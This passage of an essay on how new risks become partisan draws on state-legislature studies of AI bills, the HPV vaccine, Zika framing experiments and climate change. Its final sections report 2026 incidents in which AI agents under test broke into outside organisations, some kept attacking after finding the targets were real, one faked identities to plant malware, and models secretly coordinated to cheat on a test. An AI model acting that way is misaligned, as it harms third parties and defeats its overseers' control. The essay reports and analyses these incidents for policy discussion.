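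Neither experiment would show a spiral, because a spiral develops over time. Matthes's *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* surveyed people about unemployment three times and found that their willingness to speak changed along with their sense of which opinion was winning. Researchers could also survey AI staff repeatedly, asking each time how likely they thought a danger was and whether they had mentioned it to anyone outside their team. If staff mentioned the danger less after an attack like Trump's but still thought it as likely as before, fear would be the likely cause, but if they also thought it less likely, they may have changed their minds. Recruitment would be the hardest part, because the staff with the most to fear from speaking also have the most to fear from a questionnaire. AIWI tries to reassure them by not recording IP addresses and by letting them skip any question,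 including which company they work for.

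## How a new risk becomes partisan, and when it does not

Even if hostility keeps some people quiet, others will warn the public about a new danger. Party loyalty shapes how people see some risks but hardly affects how they see others. Americans do not fight over medical X-rays or the magnetic fields around power lines. They barely notice the genetically modified ingredients in most of their groceries, although the same ingredients bitterly divide the French. *Culturally Antagonistic Memes and the Zika Virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) uses such contrasts to suggest that the nature of a risk does not determine whether people will fight over it. If that is right, much depends on how people first hear of the risk.

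### Four triggers in the state legislatures

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) is the most detailed study of how AI becomes a partisan issue. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, the three political scientists emailed a questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 replied, about 2%, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of those who replied but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas replied. The researchers also used votes, hearings and speeches to follow AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

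The researchers looked for four partisan triggers: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which policy field the issue lands in. A policy field, called a subsystem in the study, is an area such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own experts, lobbyists and usual remedies. In many fields the parties have a long-standing dispute, and a new issue can become part of it.

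| Law | What it required | Main problem debated | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Public access to how the software works | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interview videos | Notice to applicants, and their consent | Privacy and transparency | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, amendment on AI in hiring | Reports on applicants' race and ethnicity | Racial bias | A small group of Republicans opposed |
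| Colorado 2021, AI in insurance pricing | Insurers to test their own systems and report the results | Discrimination | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Several, including discrimination | Some Republicans in favour |

In Idaho, the bill's supporters changed how they defined the problem partway through the debate. They first argued that software used in bail decisions let in racial bias, and the bill would have required proof that it did not. One legislator denied that any such bias existed, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys said the bail system was already unfair in ways that mattered more. The bill's Republican sponsor then narrowed the demand to "we need to see inside the black box", and nobody voted against it. To get that agreement, supporters gave up the requirement that the software be free of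 bias, which some of them had wanted most.

Who took part in the debates mattered there too. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release defendants without bail, helped to draft the Idaho bill, so Republicans who usually listen to business heard an industry asking for regulation. In Colorado's insurance debate, by contrast, ten insurance associations faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics spoke for the limits on facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed them, and the police were divided. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

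The parties also differed on how to regulate AI. In the survey, 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to something looser. Yet strict rules do not always divide the parties. Colorado's pause on facial recognition was stricter than its insurance law but won more Republican votes. Legislators' views also depended on how AI was used. For police use, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while for driverless cars the figures were 28% and 31%.

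Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for deliberately placing an issue in a policy field where it will be well received. Advocates already take cases to sympathetic courts or committees, but here they choose what the issue is about as well as who decides it. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which kept it from becoming another argument about crime. In Idaho, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm the state had used for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested once it seemed to be about how government uses computers.

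The study is better at showing how the triggers might work than how much each one matters. Several changed at once between Colorado's two bills, so nobody can tell whether the academics, the schools or the divided police won over the Republicans. All the laws it covers passed, so it can't show how often a trigger stops a bill from passing. The survey is also too small to establish that Democrats and Republicans agree. In it, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but the sample included only about 43 Democrats, so the true gap could easily be 20 points.

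### Why the bipartisan window narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues think early agreement on AI was partly a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican could support a duty to notify job applicants because it cost business little and implied that using AI in hiring was acceptable. A Democrat could support the same duty as a first step towards a stronger rule. They would disagree when somebody proposed the stronger rule, as happened in Illinois within two years. Meanwhile, AI became linked to issues on which the parties already had positions, and AI developers, who had been badly organised in Colorado, learned to lobby together.

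This is a plausible account of what followed, but the study's own evidence ends in 2022. For the later period, it relies on events such as Vance's speech in Paris and the renaming of the AI Safety Institute.

But in the year after that evidence ends, local US officials became less divided by party over regulating AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, while ChatGPT was making AI famous, which suggests that publicity alone does not make an issue partisan.

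The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hatz and colleagues asked officials whether government should regulate AI at all, a question general enough for a pseudo-consensus to form. When they asked about particular policies, Democrats were consistently more supportive than Republicans, even though the two parties had similar expectations of what AI would do. Party differences over policy therefore came before most of the differences over risk that pollsters found in 2026. In addition, 52% of the officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which gave them good reason to look at what their party thought.

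### Two vaccines

Risks outside AI show more clearly what happens after a trigger. In 2006 American regulators approved Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). HPV is sexually transmitted and is the main cause of cervical cancer. Federal health officials recommended the vaccine for all girls aged 11 and 12. Dozens of state legislatures then considered requiring it for school, and all but one decided against it. Hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted and also causes cancer, but states had added that vaccine to their school requirements without controversy. More than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received it by the time legislators were fighting over the HPV vaccine.

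Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, argue that the HPV vaccine became partisan because of the way it reached the public. Normally a state health board adds a vaccine to the list required for school, few people notice, and parents hear about it from a pediatrician they chose and trust. Merck apparently wanted to establish its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, before a rival arrived. It asked for fast-track approval, which at first restricted the vaccine to girls, and then funded a national campaign for laws making vaccination compulsory. Its lobbying partner, Women in Government, was known for supporting sex education and opposing limits on abortion. Merck also gave money to the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls. The state legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

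Many parents therefore first heard of the vaccine through political news about girls and sex. In the terms of the AI study, Merck's campaign had set off all four triggers. Merck might have avoided the quarrel, since religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose the vaccine if states did not make it compulsory. Rhode Island quietly required it from 2015 through the usual administrative route. By 2017, only Virginia and Washington, D.C., also required it.

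Comparing two vaccines can't rule out other explanations. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents could more easily see it as an ordinary childhood danger. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, accepts that attitudes to sex and parental authority contributed to the HPV dispute, but calls that explanation "incomplete".

Experiments support Kahan's view that signs of conflict helped divide people over the HPV vaccine. When people with opposing values read balanced information about the vaccine, they moved further apart. They moved further still when experts who seemed to share their values argued for the side they already favoured and experts with opposing values argued against it. When the experts swapped sides, the division disappeared. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* reports that news stories about a conflict,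 or merely the appearance of fictional advocates, could also widen the gap. These results offer some support for recruiting "surprising validators" such as Bannon and Sanders, at least while their followers still listen to them.

Even a well-meant complaint about partisanship may make an issue more partisan. In another experiment by the Cultural Cognition Project, people read a passage, modelled on real commentary, that described doubts about childhood vaccines as another example of hostility to science. They began to divide over vaccines along the same lines as they did over climate change and marijuana. A journalist who reports that fear of AI is now a left-wing cause could have a similar effect on readers who had no opinion yet.

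### Zika with three introductions

The Zika experiment tested more directly whether advocates can make a neutral risk divisive. Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause babies to be born with abnormally small heads. In April and May 2016, when American opinion on it did not vary with politics, Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues gave each of 2,400 adults one of three news stories, all containing the same official health advice. One story was only about public health, another began with an environmental group warning that global warming could spread the virus, and the third began with a group blaming illegal immigrants.

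The researchers compared people who valued equality and collective action, who are mostly on the left, with people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom, who are mostly on the right. They measured worry in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. After the public health story, the egalitarian group was more worried by 0.45 standard deviations, so a random member of it would be more worried than a random member of the other group about 62% of the time. After the global warming story, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 70%. After the immigration story, the hierarchical group was more worried.

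The reversal is the most convincing result, because it is hard to see why the groups would change places unless they were reacting to the introductions. The increase from 0.45 to 0.75 is weaker evidence, since it is only slightly larger than its margin of error, and even the plain story divided people somewhat (0.45). Both political stories also slightly lowered people's scores on a test of facts about Zika, by 0.12 standard deviations. People with above-average scientific understanding were the most likely to accept false statements that suited their side. Readers of the global warming story were on average slightly less worried about the virus than readers of the plain one, so the story did not draw more attention to the virus overall.

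The introductions had no effect on support for policies against Zika, perhaps because nearly everybody already favoured them. The experiment also recorded reactions to only one article, soon after people read it. Still, it gives advocates a reason not to attach a new AI risk to a cause they already care about, even if the connection seems natural. In a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the researchers accused advocates of "seeking to cash in on the public fear of Zika" by linking it to their own causes.

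### How far AI resembles climate change

Climate change is the precedent AI safety advocates most fear. Over several decades it went from a scientific question to a test of party membership, and better evidence did not bring the parties together. Kahan and colleagues found that Americans who understood science better were more divided over the danger. The Law & Public Policy Blog at Temple University explains that people used their greater skill to defend what their group believed. If opinion on AI went the same way, more careful evidence about a new risk might persuade only those already inclined to believe it. Trump has encouraged the comparison by calling both dangers hoaxes.

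The biggest difference is how the industries behave. Oil companies spent years encouraging doubt about climate science, whereas the heads of leading AI companies have signed a statement about extinction. AI companies also publish evidence against their own products. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins by its own models that the victims had not noticed, and encouraged other laboratories to look for similar cases. The hole in the ozone layer may be a closer precedent. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of the chemicals responsible, came to support international limits, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1988 with no votes against.

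Many people distrust an AI company's warnings about its own technology and see them as either advertising or an attempt to crush competitors. An oil company that admitted to causing climate change would have been easier to believe, because it would have had no obvious way to profit from the admission.

AI also differs from climate change in the evidence available. Scientists have measured temperatures for more than a century and mostly agree on the cause of the warming, while researchers disagree widely about whether AI could cause extinction. Voters therefore have more reason to doubt the worst warnings about AI, and their beliefs can depend more on party loyalty. On the other hand, an AI incident can have a date, a victim and a company that admits responsibility, whereas no company admits responsibility for a heatwave. Both parties are also still divided over AI, so a Republican can oppose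 the industry without deserting the party. Bannon's followers do so, and the climate debate had no equivalent group.

### One set of facts, two warnings

The break-ins of summer 2026 are a good test of the four triggers. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). In each test, a model had to find secret information hidden on another network. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company running the tests had left it connected to the internet. The newest model stopped attacking after it found evidence that it was on the open internet,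 but older models continued.

More cases followed. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reported on 5 August that one agent had faked identities to plant malicious software and another had broken into a real website. The two statements below are invented for illustration, but both start from the facts known by the end of July. A person could offer the first as a security incident for existing agencies to deal with:

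> AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into the computers of four outside organisations. Anthropic's agents could reach the internet because of a mistake in setting up the tests. Companies should have to check that a test is sealed off before starting it, and tell the federal cybersecurity agency within three days if an agent gets out.

Another person could offer the same events as proof that extinction is coming:

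> AI agents have escaped from their makers and attacked other companies. This proves that the people who build these systems cannot control them, and the systems grow more powerful every few months. A superintelligent one will escape too, and it will kill everyone. Governments must stop companies from building it.

The security statement defines the problem as a break-in, which neither party defends. Its proposed remedy is a check and a report, the kind of light rule that Republican legislators accepted in Illinois. Its natural witnesses are security engineers and victims, and agencies such as the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation already work in the field. The extinction statement defines the problem as extinction, a risk that the president has called a hoax, and its proposed remedy is a ban, the strictest tool available. Its best-known witnesses would be people whom Trump's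 allies already attack, such as Amodei, and no existing agency is responsible for preventing extinction.

Even the security statement could become partisan. Republicans have accused the federal cybersecurity agency of policing speech about elections, so some might resist expanding its role. Victims also have their own interests. Hugging Face distributes AI models that anyone can download, and after it was breached, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, presented the attack as proof that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). A safety advocate might conclude from the same attack that fewer people should have such models.

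Neither statement is entirely accurate. The security version explains why Anthropic's agents could reach the internet, but not why some of them carried on once they had evidence that the targets were real. It also leaves out that OpenAI's models broke out of an environment meant to contain them. Someone who heard only this version might fix the test environments and never ask about the agents' behaviour. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that a group of models was using a secret message board to work out how to cheat on a test, which a setup mistake does not explain either.

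The extinction version goes far beyond what the incidents prove. ABC News quoted Anthropic as having seen "no evidence" in its three cases "of a model pursuing a goal of its own". The models were trying to complete the test they were given, with their usual safeguards deliberately relaxed. The newest model stopped, which is a small sign that control can improve. A break-in also doesn't show how an AI would kill everyone. But the extinction version raises the question of what a much more capable system might do after the same kind of mistake, which the other version leaves out. News coverage often leaned towards the extinction version. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's models "rogue". The headline of Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also used the word, but in quotation marks.

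The security statement would probably win more votes, because people can support it without accepting the prediction of extinction. But it could produce another pseudo-consensus, in which legislators pass a rule about test environments and feel that they have dealt with AI. The action proposed in the extinction statement is closer in scale to the danger its author fears, but listeners who reject the prediction may also dismiss the break-ins, which really happened. A more accurate speaker could begin with the break-ins, add that some agents carried on after signs that the targets were real, and admit that nobody knows how more capable systems would behave. Engagious had some success with a script in roughly that order.

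Somebody worried about the suffering of AI systems would find it much harder to write a version like the first, because there is no incident to report and no agency to investigate one. Animal welfare is perhaps the nearest field, but its laws and experts deal with living creatures. Subsystem shopping works only if there is a suitable field to choose. Without one, the first well-known politician to champion or mock the idea may determine which party it becomes associated with.
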